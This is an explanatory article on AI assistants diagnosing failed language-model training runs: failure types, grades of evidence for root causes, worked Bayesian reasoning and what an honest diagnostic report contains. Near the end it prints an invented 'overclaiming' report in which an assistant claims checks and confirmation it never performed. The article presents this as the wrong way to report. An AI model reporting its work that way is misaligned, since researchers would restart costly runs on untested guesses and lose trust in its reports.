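# Honest reporting of uncertainty by AI assistants diagnosing failed training runs

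## What is an AI assistant asked to do when a training run fails?

A training run is one execution of the process that fits a machine-learning model to data. Large runs occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months, and they often go wrong. The program may crash, the processors may stall, or the finished model may perform worse than it should. Engineers used to diagnose these problems themselves by reading logs and rerunning jobs. They now hand part of this work to AI assistants, which are language models that can read files, run commands and write code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Codex, its coding assistant, to monitor and debug the training run for GPT‑5.3‑Codex.

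The assistant's report may include a cause it has tested, a guess, or a dead end, meaning a line of investigation that ruled a cause out or settled nothing. These can look alike in writing, and a researcher deciding whether to throw away a week of computing needs to tell them apart.

### How a training run works

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training usually starts with random values and changes them in many small steps. In each step, the program feeds the model a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that measures the model's error. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The program then works backward through the model to compute a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A procedure called the optimizer uses the gradients to move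 each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, which, along with a few counters, make up the optimizer state.

The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer state. After a failure, engineers restart from the latest good checkpoint and lose only the work done since. The copy has to be complete. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of Amazon's system for checking training software, describes a run that restarted without restoring the optimizer's step count. No error message appeared, but the loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02%.

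A large model does not fit on one processor, so engineers spread it over many GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic), which exchange results at every step. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), which presents a tool for locating faults in such runs, explains why this makes diagnosis hard. If one GPU never reaches the exchange, the others wait for it, and a healthy GPU may be the first to report a timeout. If one GPU computes a wrong number, the exchange mixes that number into every GPU's results and hides where it came from. Very different faults can therefore produce the same symptom. The researcher wants to find the root cause, the factor whose removal would have prevented the failure, but the symptom may appear far from it.

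Failures are routine in large training runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring Meta job of about 32,000 GPUs, 78% of them from hardware. For 100,000 GPUs, it gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes. Smaller clusters have fewer failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup Inc., 2026) reports 17 in 55 days on 504 GPUs.

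Most of these failures don't need a capable assistant, because monitoring software often spots the broken server, removes it and restarts the job. The rest take longer to diagnose. Meta's count includes 37 interruptions from numerical trouble, such as invalid values or hardware that returned wrong numbers without raising an error. Engineers traced them to seven servers, in investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. Wen and colleagues cite figures from another company's platform, where failures escalated to specialists took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose.

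### What can go wrong

A crash is the easiest anomaly to notice because the program stops and usually leaves an error message, but the message may describe only the symptom. In one of Amazon's cases, a run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on short texts and then ran out of memory on longer ones, and the log didn't show which operation was responsible.

In a hang, the program keeps running but makes no progress. The first attempt to train Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on several servers hung before finishing its first step. Every GPU was busy, the log stayed empty, and one exchange of data remained pending on a single GPU.

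A slowdown is harder to see because the loss still falls as it should. Each step takes longer, and since all the GPUs wait for the slowest, one weak component can hold back the whole job. Operators at Lablup repeatedly took the same few servers out of service because training ran slowly on them. Such servers may produce no error code, and the operators noticed them only by comparing speeds across jobs.

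Other anomalies show up in the loss, such as spikes, which are sudden rises. Many subside without help. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), on training the small language model SmolLM3, treats a spike as a possible sign of either a hiccup or something worse. The worse case is divergence, in which the loss climbs and does not come back down, or turns into an invalid value called NaN ("not a number"). The trouble can begin long before the loss curve changes. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025), a report on training with newly introduced AI chips, shows an instability that the team detected only after 25,000 steps. The same report lists a run that failed because some parameters had badly chosen starting values. The failure wasted 15 days of training and took 14 days to diagnose.

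The last kind of failure is the silent one, in which the run finishes, or could finish, but the result is wrong. When engineers loaded the model gpt-oss-20b for further training, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of some of its matrices. The matrices were square, so no shape check caught the mistake. The loss started at 17.08, instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives, and then fell as it would in a healthy run. In another case, the part of the training data that the model learns from never included the marker that ends a reply, so the model did not learn to stop.

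Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found, 32 were silent. They searched newly released models with checks designed to expose such faults, so the proportion may differ in ordinary runs. Still, the findings show that a falling loss is weak evidence that a run is working correctly. Hugging Face found a similar problem about one trillion tokens (word fragments) into the SmolLM3 run. The loss looked fine, but the model scored below a smaller predecessor at the same stage. The cause was that several GPUs shared a random seed when each should have had its own, and the team started the run again.

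### What the assistant has to work with

An assistant diagnosing a failed run typically gets the logs, which are the messages the program wrote as it ran, and the metrics, which are measurements over time such as loss, throughput, chip temperature and network errors. It can read the source code and the configuration file, which contains the settings for the run. Sometimes it can also launch small jobs, such as a few steps on one server or a shortened run with one setting changed.

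That last permission, to run jobs, matters most because it lets an assistant change something and see what follows, rather than only find things that happened together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. This is a developer's short account of its own model's success, but the steps it describes are a good way to diagnose a failure.

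Amazon's setup has more safeguards. The agent chooses which checks to run and proposes causes, but fixed rules determine whether a check has passed, and a human reviewer approves the plan and confirms each problem.

### One diagnosis from prompt to answer

*Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes several diagnoses in enough detail to retrace them. AMD, which makes the GPUs in question and built the diagnostic tool, published it on its company blog, and all five cases are successes. The tool is a set of written runbooks that tell commercial coding assistants such as Claude Code which measurements to query and how to interpret them. The assistant can read logs, metrics and code, but AMD prevents it from submitting, cancelling or changing jobs on the cluster so that a mistake can't damage a live run.

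In one case, a mixture-of-experts model was training on 192 GPUs. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Around step 450, throughput began to decline without any error. The user's one-sentence request was to explain why.

The assistant checked the hardware first. GPU temperatures were normal, and power draw held steady at about 916 watts. The fast network between the servers showed no retransmitted data, the number of threads competing for each server's CPUs had not grown, and the disks were not under pressure. The assistant then turned to the training metrics and found that the load-balance loss had jumped at the same step where throughput began to fall. This loss is a penalty added to the training objective to keep the router from sending everything to a handful of experts. The assistant concluded that nothing in the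 cluster was broken and that the model's behavior had changed, because the penalty had forced the router into a new pattern that required more communication in every step.

The assistant's conclusion about the cluster rests on a broad set of measurements, though it would have missed a fault that none of them captures. Its conclusion about the router rests on timing and a plausible mechanism. The program computes the load-balance loss from the routing, so a jump in that loss means the routing had already become uneven. Uneven routing can slow a run by itself, because the other GPUs have to wait for those with the busiest experts, so the penalty may have been a symptom rather than the cause. Huang and Gu report no rerun that would separate these two explanations. They do report one for another case, in which the assistant blamed four servers with network faults. The user ran the job again without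 those servers, and throughput rose from 2,520 to 3,287 tokens per GPU per second.

Huang and Gu acknowledge that several of the cases were hard to attribute at first and needed correction along the way. They also note that missing metrics can leave the assistant without enough evidence and that simultaneous faults can mislead it. They advise operators to confirm its recommendations independently before any high-impact action.

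The fault-finding system in *SIGMA* uses three AI agents. The first proposes a hypothesis, such as a network fault. The second writes code that scores how abnormal each server's behavior is compared with its own past and with its peers, which should behave alike in a synchronized run. The third weighs the scores and either settles on a diagnosis or sends comments back to the first agent. *SIGMA* treats the result as a "high-confidence, but still unverified, hypothesis" until the suspect server has been isolated and the job has recovered.

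Microsoft tested its agents on a 2,048-chip run that stopped in July 2025 when its loss became NaN. The agents first flagged seven servers, then narrowed the list to one, which had a history of abnormal log entries and had been the first to show trouble. Isolating that server confirmed the diagnosis, according to the report. This is only one case. At the time, engineers used the system offline as an aid, and Microsoft had not yet put it in charge of live runs.

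### Being wrong and being dishonest

A few terms describe how a diagnosis can mislead.

- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often such statements prove right. If an assistant gives "80% likely a faulty GPU" for twenty crashes, about sixteen of them should turn out to come from faulty GPUs.
- Overclaiming is reporting more certainty, more checking or more success than the record of the work supports. An assistant overclaims if it writes "I verified the fix" while the test job is still waiting in the queue.
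- Sycophancy is agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. A researcher suspects that the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) is too high, and the assistant agrees, although it has just found a corrupted data file.
- A hallucinated explanation is a plausible account of why something happened that no observation supports. The assistant blames a loss spike on a bad batch of text without ever having opened the data.

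Whether a report is honest doesn't depend on whether its diagnosis is correct. Suppose a run diverges and the assistant writes, "The learning rate is my best guess; I have not tested it." If the cause turns out to be a corrupted file, the report was still honest, and the researcher knew to check before acting. Now suppose the learning rate was to blame, but the assistant wrote that it had confirmed this with a rerun that never took place. That report was dishonest despite the correct diagnosis, and a researcher who learns to trust such reports will sooner or later restart an expensive run based on a guess.

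"Dishonest" here means that the assistant's report does not match the work behind it, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Intent is much harder to establish. A reader can look for a mismatch in the record of what the assistant ran, even before anyone knows the true cause of the failure. Calibration takes longer to judge because it is a property of a series of statements. One wrong diagnosis given with 80% confidence does not show bad calibration, since one in five such diagnoses should be wrong.

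Huang and Gu call a change in expert routing the root cause in AMD's throughput case. "The system metrics are clean, and a change in expert routing is the most likely explanation, though no rerun has tested it" would be an honest report of the evidence whether or not routing was to blame.

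## When is the cause of a failure established?

An AI assistant can propose a cause for a failed training run in seconds, but finding out whether it is right may take days of computing. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the Hugging Face team's account, describes repeated slowdowns in the training of SmolLM3. The engineers first suspected storage and moved the data to fast disks inside the servers, but the slowdowns continued. The program that fed data to the model was building an index that grew with every step, and the slowdowns ended when the team replaced that program. Storage had been a sensible guess, and the team had to test it to learn that it would not solve the problem.

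### Why a tested cause costs more than a plausible one

Many different faults produce the same symptom, such as a loss spike. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average of squared gradients and takes smaller steps where that average is large. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a small model whose loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the average had been shrinking, which lets the steps grow until training becomes unstable. Other researchers attribute spikes to abnormal behavior in attention, the part of a model that relates the words of a text to one another. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) lists several competing explanations and describes the causes as "still under intense discussion". *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism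 behind spikes in large runs as an open problem. An assistant that knows this literature can offer a plausible mechanism for almost any spike, but being able to do so is not evidence that the mechanism caused the spike.

Testing the mechanism may take as many GPUs as the original run because some faults, as Wen and colleagues note, appear only at full scale or after many steps.

A failure may not repeat even when a run resumes from the same checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of open models, describes a loss spike in the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. The loss rose from 0.9 to 18 around step 199,555, and the team resumed ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked within a few steps. The other passed without a spike, although the team describes no change between attempts.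 If an engineer had adjusted a setting just before that attempt, the adjustment would have seemed to fix the problem, and at this rate of recurrence even a useless adjustment would seem to work one time in six.

The team then rolled back further, to step 196,000. This time the run passed the trouble spot, and so did four later resumes from step 199,500. If the old rate is taken at face value, the chance of five clean passes in a row was about 1 in 7,800, so the rollback almost certainly made a difference. But it had removed one spike and left the model prone to more, which appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 before another rollback got it past that stretch.

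A fix can also work permanently without proving the diagnosis behind it. The engineers training Marin 32B, an openly developed language model, noticed that large gradients tended to come before spikes, so they tightened the cap on gradient size. When the spikes continued, they also capped the size of the optimizer's updates, and then skipped unusually large updates altogether. By step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer state stabilized the run for a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimizer also failed. The spikes disappeared after the team added QK-Norm, a normalization step inside attention.

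The success of QK-Norm is good evidence that the instability involved attention, but much weaker evidence that the missing normalization caused it. The team's earlier runs at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters had been stable without QK-Norm, and Marin notes that the developers of Llama 3 seem to have trained much larger models without it too. Better settings might also have saved the run.

### Grades of evidence

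Evidence for a suspected cause comes in grades. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Coincidence in time. Something else changed when the run failed. In the largest K2-Horizon model's run, unusually large gradients in the last ten steps before a spike went with higher odds of one. The team declined to treat this as a warning, because the rise may already be part of the spike.
2. A plausible mechanism. Someone can explain, step by step, how the suspected cause would produce the symptom. The diagnosis of AMD's slow run, which blamed the expert router, got this far.
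3. A discriminating test. The investigator runs a check whose result should differ depending on which suspected cause is true. Moving a job to other servers separates a broken server from a bug in the code, since the bug would move with the job.
4. A rerun with one change. The investigator repeats the failed job with only the suspected cause removed, and the failure does not return.
5. Reproduction on demand. The investigator can bring the failure back by restoring the suspected cause, and stop it again by taking the cause away.

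A suspected cause is verified once it has passed a test that distinguishes it from other explanations, ideally a rerun with one change. Investigators often change several things at once because they want the run to work and don't have time to find out why it failed. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a team's attempt to explain loss spikes in a chemistry model. The spikes appeared with every tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces), and the team could not trace them to particular data. The spikes stopped in a run that changed both the position of the normalization layers and how quickly Adam discounts old gradients. That combination is worth reusing, but the run can't show which change mattered.

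Marin restarted its last phase of training with a new shuffling method and a cleaner set of mathematical texts, and two anomalies went away. The team attributed the first, a shift in the training loss, to poor shuffling. It attributed the second, a very low score on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), to test questions that had leaked into the training data. Both attributions are reasonable, since each change has an obvious link to one anomaly. But the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 in a run with both changes, so the rise alone doesn't show which change caused it.

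The order of the grades is a rule of thumb, and a precise numerical prediction can be stronger evidence than a single noisy rerun. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes faint dips in the loss that recurred throughout training. The software had sorted the texts so that duplicates fell at about the same position in each of the 16 blocks of data that made up a training phase. If the duplicates caused the dips, each phase should have 16 evenly spaced dips, which is what the team saw. The developers left the duplicates in place because removing them would have been difficult, so they never tested whether the dips would disappear without them, but few other causes would produce that pattern.

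*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) reached the highest grade for establishing the cause of a failure that users had been reporting for more than two years. Small GPT-2 models trained normally for several thousand steps, and then the loss exploded. This happened when training combined flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention, with BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

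Qiu and Yao first recorded the order of the batches in a failing run and reused it in every later run, so that chance differences in the data would not affect the comparison. Flash attention processes its matrices in blocks, but the loss still exploded when they turned this off, which ruled out block processing as the cause. Next they measured the weights in every layer and found abnormal growth in the second. Using flash attention only in that layer reproduced the failure, and switching only that layer to standard attention prevented it. They then narrowed the fault to one intermediate result and found that computing it with 32-bit numbers stabilized training. They could run all these tests because the model was small and failed reliably on four GPUs.

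### The PaLM loss spikes

The standard example of a fix that worked without fully explaining the failure comes from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google described in 2022. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch sizes during training, recounts that the run had roughly 20 loss spikes. The team responded to each spike by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipping the data that had triggered it. Training then continued, so the skipped batches appeared to contain bad text.

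The PaLM team tested whether the text in certain batches was enough to cause a loss spike by feeding the same batches to the model from different checkpoints. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that no spikes appeared. If the text alone could cause a spike, it should have caused one from those checkpoints too. A spike seems to have needed both a particular batch and a model in a particular state. Skipping the batch worked because it removed one of those conditions.

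Later work supports this reading. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the training of the Ling models, attributes spikes to specific interactions between the data and the optimizer state. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches with spikes often contained long repeated sequences of words. A sequence that caused a spike in a large model could fail to cause one in a smaller model, or after the developers reshuffled the data. Such sequences also appeared in batches without spikes. Filtering them out still made spikes rarer on average, so the data clearly contributed to them.

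Chen and colleagues tested the fix in small models they had deliberately made unstable. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring the earlier optimizer state only delayed the next spike a little. Masking as few as 0.2% of the tokens, those with the highest loss, hid the spikes but made the model learn less well. In these runs, the tendency to spike came from the parameters or the optimizer state, and the batch only determined when a spike occurred.

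Sometimes the data is the main problem. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* traces two spikes at the very start of training to passages with almost no variety, such as one token repeated through an entire text. An assistant that finds such a passage in the data at a spike has a good candidate for the cause, and should test it next with the PaLM replay.

### A root cause that later runs contradicted

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually run one piece of software to generate answers quickly and another to update the model's parameters. The two round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. Many runs improve for a while and then collapse, and this mismatch grows around the time of the collapse.

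Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, named the coarse rounding of BF16 as a root cause of the mismatch between training and inference. They switched to FP16, another 16-bit format, which covers a smaller range of numbers but represents them eight times more finely. The mismatch almost vanished and training became more stable. They repeated the comparison with several algorithms, several model families and two software frameworks. Because each comparison changed only the number format, the results are strong evidence that rounding contributed to the mismatch and instability in those runs.

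Four months later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Beyond Precision* that switching to FP16 had not prevented collapse in their experiments. In one run, accuracy fell at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the mismatch stayed small, so they concluded that it grows out of the training process and isn't only a fixed flaw in the arithmetic. BF16 rounding can't be the root cause of such collapses in general, since runs also collapse without it. The success of the lower learning rate doesn't establish the cause either, because smaller steps reduce many kinds of instability.

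*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) then reported a different rounding problem. The training software keeps its parameters as 32-bit numbers and sends a 16-bit copy to the software that generates answers. Most updates are so small that they disappear when the copy is rounded to 16 bits. In one model, only 0.4 to 0.5% of the copied parameters changed at each step, and the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind. The usual mismatch check can't detect the lag because both probabilities it compares come from the rounded parameters.

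Gao and Gao tested this directly. On 64 logic puzzles, one training step raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.84 when the software generating the answers received the parameters at full precision. With the rounded copy, accuracy stayed at 0.19 over three steps. Their remedy combines a rounding rule that is correct on average with a training step that computes with the same copy that generated the answers. They tried neither change, each one alone, and both together. The new training step alone changed nothing. With the new rounding alone, runs broke down, and one version fell to zero accuracy in all four long runs. The remedy worked only when both changes were made. An investigator who changed only the rounding would have seen the runs get worse and might have wrongly ruled out rounding as a cause.

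Even this explanation doesn't cover every collapse. On one set of puzzles, every run with ordinary rounding collapsed. Three of the four runs with the new method stayed stable, but the fourth fell from above 0.5 to 0.34 in its last fifteen steps. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a small pilot on a robot-control model, with only one random seed per setting, in which removing the rounding did not prevent collapse.

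An assistant that had read only the 2025 paper could have offered a published root cause, a clear mechanism and a simple fix for the next collapsed run. But the explanation would be only plausible for that run until someone changed the number format and observed the result.

### How Plumbline traces a fault

Plumbline, Amazon's system for checking training software, includes a procedure for tracing a symptom to a verified cause. Wen and colleagues describe it as follows.

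1. An AI agent reads the records that the failed job wrote on every GPU and forms a hypothesis.
2. It narrows the fault down level by level, from the whole run to a GPU and a phase of the training step, then to a component of the model, an operation and finally a line of code.
3. At each level it picks the least expensive test that could prove the hypothesis wrong. This may be a small job on fewer servers, or a single operation run on an ordinary processor.
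4. It reruns the failed job with one change and with the debugging tools switched off, to confirm the cause or the fix.
5. It names a check that would catch the same problem next time.

If no hypothesis remains that a single job could test, a human reviewer decides what to do.

The rule in step 3 excludes tests that would come out the same way whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose the agent suspects that long texts exhaust the memory. A successful run on short texts would fit that hypothesis, but also most others. A run on long texts using a single server could count against it and takes little compute. Starting with small tests makes sense because many early hypotheses turn out to be wrong. But a small test may leave out whatever made the large job fail, so the procedure returns to the full job at the end.

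In one published case, a DeepSeek-V4-Flash run on eight servers ran out of memory on longer texts. Its records showed that every GPU handling the last group of layers had tried to allocate a single block of hundreds of gigabytes, more than twice its free memory. The agent tried long texts on one server and got the same error in about three minutes, even when it changed how the work was divided among the GPUs. The single-server test ruled out communication between the servers as the cause.

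The agent then read the code and found an operation in the attention layers that looks up stored entries for each token. During the backward pass, this operation reserved memory for every entry, including those it had not looked up. For b texts of L tokens, each with n stored entries, the code would need room for (b × L) × (b × n) × 512 numbers. A small run on a CPU confirmed the behavior, and the formula exactly matched all 16 logged memory requests. The agent used about half an hour of one server's time to find the cause.

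A test can reject a hypothesis only if its result is reliable, and training software gives slightly different numbers each time it runs. For one of its main checks, Plumbline therefore measures the normal variation first and reports a failure only when the error exceeds four times that level. In the runs Wen and colleagues examined, the error was at most 3.44 times the normal variation for healthy code, and at least 4.35 times for code with a known defect that failed the check. The gap is narrow, so the threshold may need adjusting for other models. When a check can't complete its comparison, Plumbline records the result as inconclusive rather than a pass.

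Wen and colleagues report that the procedure located the cause of all 61 problems they found and confirmed a fix or workaround for each. Fifty of the diagnoses traced the cause to the code itself. A second agent rebuilt each finding from the raw records before a human reviewed it. These results come from the system's developers and don't include how many wrong hypotheses the agent tried or how often the reviewer corrected it. Most of the problems were software faults that recur whenever the same code runs on the same input. A spike at step 199,538 of a very large run, by contrast, can't be reproduced in three minutes on a single server. The results also don't measure how accurately AI systems diagnose faults when an outside evaluator knows the answer.

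### A worked example

Probabilities can help keep track of evidence that is weaker than a rerun with one change. In an invented example, a run has a loss spike, and an assistant considers four possible causes. Before any testing, it assigns a probability of 0.35 to bad data, 0.35 to optimizer instability, 0.15 to faulty hardware and 0.15 to a recent code change.

The assistant replays the same batches from an earlier checkpoint, as the PaLM team did, and sees no spike. It then estimates the probability of a clean replay under each possible cause. Bad data should cause a spike from nearly any checkpoint, so the assistant estimates 0.1. An unstable optimizer might not yet have been unstable at the earlier checkpoint, so it estimates 0.7. A passing hardware fault would probably not recur, so it estimates 0.9. The new code would still be running and would probably cause the spike again, so it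 estimates 0.3.

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding estimate, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one. For the optimizer, the product is 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245. The four products add up to 0.46, so the optimizer's updated probability is 0.245 / 0.46, or about 0.53.

The assistant then reruns the job from the last checkpoint before the spike, on other machines, and the spike returns. The spike would be likely to return if the cause were bad data (0.9), an unstable optimizer (0.8) or the new code (0.9), and very unlikely to return if it were a hardware fault (0.05). If the two tests are independent given the cause, the assistant can apply the same rule again, starting from the updated probabilities.

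| Suspected cause | Before testing | Chance of a clean replay | After the replay | Chance of a spike on other machines | After both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Optimizer instability | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Faulty hardware | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Code change | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

The replay is strong evidence against bad data, and the rerun on other machines nearly rules out a hardware fault. Neither test does much to show whether the optimizer or the code change caused the failure, because both used the new code. The obvious next step is to restore the old code and rerun from the last checkpoint.

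A probability of 0.71 makes the optimizer the most likely cause, but an assistant that called it the established cause would be overclaiming. The figure also depends on guesses. If the probability that an unstable optimizer would give a clean replay is 0.4 instead of 0.7, the final figure drops to 0.59. The calculation also assumes that the two tests are independent. If the assistant had switched on the same debugging option in both, and that option affected the spike, the second result should count for less than it does in the calculation.

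The biggest risk is that the list leaves out the true cause. Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the listed causes, so one can look convincing just because the others fit the results worse. Suppose the spike came from a particular batch meeting a particular model state, as the PaLM spikes seem to have done. The replay from the earlier checkpoint would be clean because the model state is different, and the spike would return from the last checkpoint because the state is nearly the same. If this explanation is added to the list with a starting probability of 0.2, the others are scaled down to make room, and each of the two results has a probability of 0.9 under it, then the same test results leave it at 0.42, and optimizer instability ends at 0.41 instead of 0.71.

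### When several causes act together

The PaLM spikes illustrate an objection to searching for a root cause at all. On this view, failures in a complex system come from several conditions that happen to coincide, and anyone who singles out one of them is only choosing what to blame.

Chen and colleagues provide a clear case in their study of runs that look healthy for most of their length and then diverge for good. The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Adam slowly pushes the average score away from zero. With exact arithmetic this shift would be harmless. Each probability is the exponential of one score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so adding the same amount to every score cancels out. But a 16-bit number has few digits, and as the scores grow, fewer digits remain for the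 differences between them, so the probabilities become inaccurate.

When Chen and colleagues combined Adam with 16-bit numbers in the last layer, the runs diverged. With 32-bit numbers in that layer, the scores still grew, but all five runs stayed stable. When they kept the 16-bit numbers and replaced Adam in that layer with a simpler optimizer, the scores hardly grew and training was stable again. They used small models and unusually high learning rates, and they caution that spikes in larger models may behave differently.

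Either change prevents the failure, so both the optimizer and the number format count as root causes. The objection is right that there need not be only one, but the choice is not arbitrary, because the experiments identified both factors and showed that neither was enough to cause the failure by itself. An engineer can then choose the more convenient fix, which here is probably the simpler optimizer, since 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer is slow and uses a lot of memory.

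Qiu and Yao also found two causes behind their exploding loss. The rounding errors were biased in one direction, and the errors from different tokens and steps had a similar structure, so they added up instead of cancelling as they normally would. Their fix corrects the rounding bias, which was enough to stabilize training. The evidence that the errors had a similar structure comes from measurements inside the model.

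Redundant causes are harder to find. Suppose a run's storage and data loader are each slow enough to hold it back. Fixing only one leaves the run slow, so someone who changes one thing per rerun would wrongly rule out both. For this reason, the slowdowns that continued after Hugging Face moved its data don't prove that the old storage had been fast enough.

When two faults are suspected, investigators can fix both, confirm that the problem is gone, and then bring back one fault at a time. They can also test every combination, as Gao and Gao did with the two parts of their remedy. Two suspected faults require four runs, but ten would require 1,024, which is too expensive for a large model. In practice, investigators verify a cause against the few alternatives they thought of and could afford to test.

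## What should an honest diagnosis report?

An assistant can verify a cause only against the alternatives it thought of, and many investigations stop before they verify anything. The researcher who reads the report usually didn't watch the work. They have to decide whether to restart the run, change a setting or keep looking, so they need to know how far the assistant got. An honest report covers:

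- What the assistant observed, and where. A step number, server name or log file lets someone else check it.
- What it inferred. In AMD's slow run, the assistant inferred from normal temperature, power, network and disk readings that nothing in the cluster was broken.
- What it guessed. In the same case, no test backed its claim that a penalty in the loss had pushed the model's router into a slower pattern.
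- What it ruled out, and by which test.
- What it did not examine. A reader may otherwise assume that it checked all the obvious suspects.
- How confident it is in the leading cause.
- Which test to run next, what that test costs, and what each result would mean.

An assistant can easily mistake an inference for an observation. For example, it might report that GPU 17 failed when the log shows only that GPU 17 was the first to report a timeout. The GPU may be healthy. The researcher's statements need the same care. If the researcher wrote "nothing changed since the last good run", the assistant knows only that the researcher believes this. It doesn't know that the code is the same until it compares the two versions.

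### Why dead ends belong in the report

A report should include the attempts that did not lead to the cause, even though they will be most of what the assistant tried and will make the report longer and harder to read. Otherwise, the next person to investigate will think of the same obvious causes and spend the same GPU-hours testing them, as will the next session of the same assistant if it has no memory of this one.

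Meta's researchers kept a logbook of their failures while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and published it with the model in 2022. In the accompanying paper, *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models*, Susan Zhang and colleagues also describe what they tried when the loss kept diverging. They switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. They reset the loss scaler, a multiplier that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, which helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. Lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint let training continue. A team with similar trouble can read this and try lowering the learning rate before changing the optimizer.

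Failed adjustments also change how much a success means. When the largest K2-Horizon model kept spiking, about one attempt in six got through without any change to the settings. If an assistant tried ten useless adjustments on a run like that, one per attempt, the chance that at least one would seem to work is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%. If the assistant reports only the adjustment that seemed to work, the researcher sees what looks like a successful rerun with one change. If the report includes the failed adjustments, the researcher can see that the clean run may have been luck and ask for a repeat.

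The report should distinguish causes that a test ruled out from causes whose tests were inconclusive. A test rules out a cause when its result would have been very unlikely if that cause were real. A test is inconclusive if it did not finish, or if its result was about as likely whether or not the cause was real.

A report has to name the causes that each test counted against, because a test can nearly rule out one cause and barely help to distinguish between the others. In the previous section's invented example of a loss spike, the rerun on other machines nearly ruled out a hardware fault, but it gave almost no evidence on whether the cause was an unstable optimizer or a recent code change. An entry such as "Reran on other machines: done" would leave this out.

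Searches that find nothing cause the same confusion. A reader may take "I found no hardware errors in the logs" to mean that the hardware is fine. But some faulty chips return wrong numbers without logging an error, so an honest report would add that the logs can't rule out this kind of fault.

### Two reports on the same loss spike

Here are two reports that an assistant might write at the end of that invented investigation. It has run two tests, and its estimates stand at 71% for an unstable optimizer, 15% for the code change, 11% for bad data and 2% for faulty hardware. The step numbers and loss values are also invented. The first report overclaims:

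> The root cause of the loss spike at step 41,200 was that the optimizer became unstable. I thoroughly checked the data, the hardware and the code and ruled them out. Two tests confirmed the diagnosis. I have changed the optimizer setting responsible, which fixes the problem, so you can restart the full run.

The second is honest:

> The loss spike at step 41,200 most likely came from an unstable optimizer. I put that at about 70%, counting only the four causes I considered, and I have not confirmed it. I suggest holding the full rerun until the test described below is done. The loss rose from 2.1 to 6.8 in 20 steps. I replayed the same batches from the checkpoint at step 38,000 and saw no spike, so bad data is unlikely (about 11%). I reran the job from the checkpoint at step 41,000 on other machines and the spike came back, so a hardware fault is very unlikely (about 2%). Both tests used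 Monday's code change, so I can't tell from them whether that change is to blame (about 15%). I tried to inspect the optimizer's state just before the spike, but the run had not saved it. I did not read the text in the batches. The next test is two short reruns from step 41,000, one with the old code and one with the new code and a changed optimizer setting. Together they need about 2,000 GPU-hours. If only the optimizer change removes the spike, I would go ahead with the full rerun.

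| Overclaiming report | Honest report | What the assistant actually knows |
|---|---|---|
| "I found the root cause" | "most likely came from", "I have not confirmed it" | No rerun has removed the suspected cause. |
| "I thoroughly checked" | "I did not read the text in the batches" | It replayed the batches but never opened them. |
| "the code and ruled them out" | "neither can tell me whether that change is to blame" | Both tests ran with the new code. |
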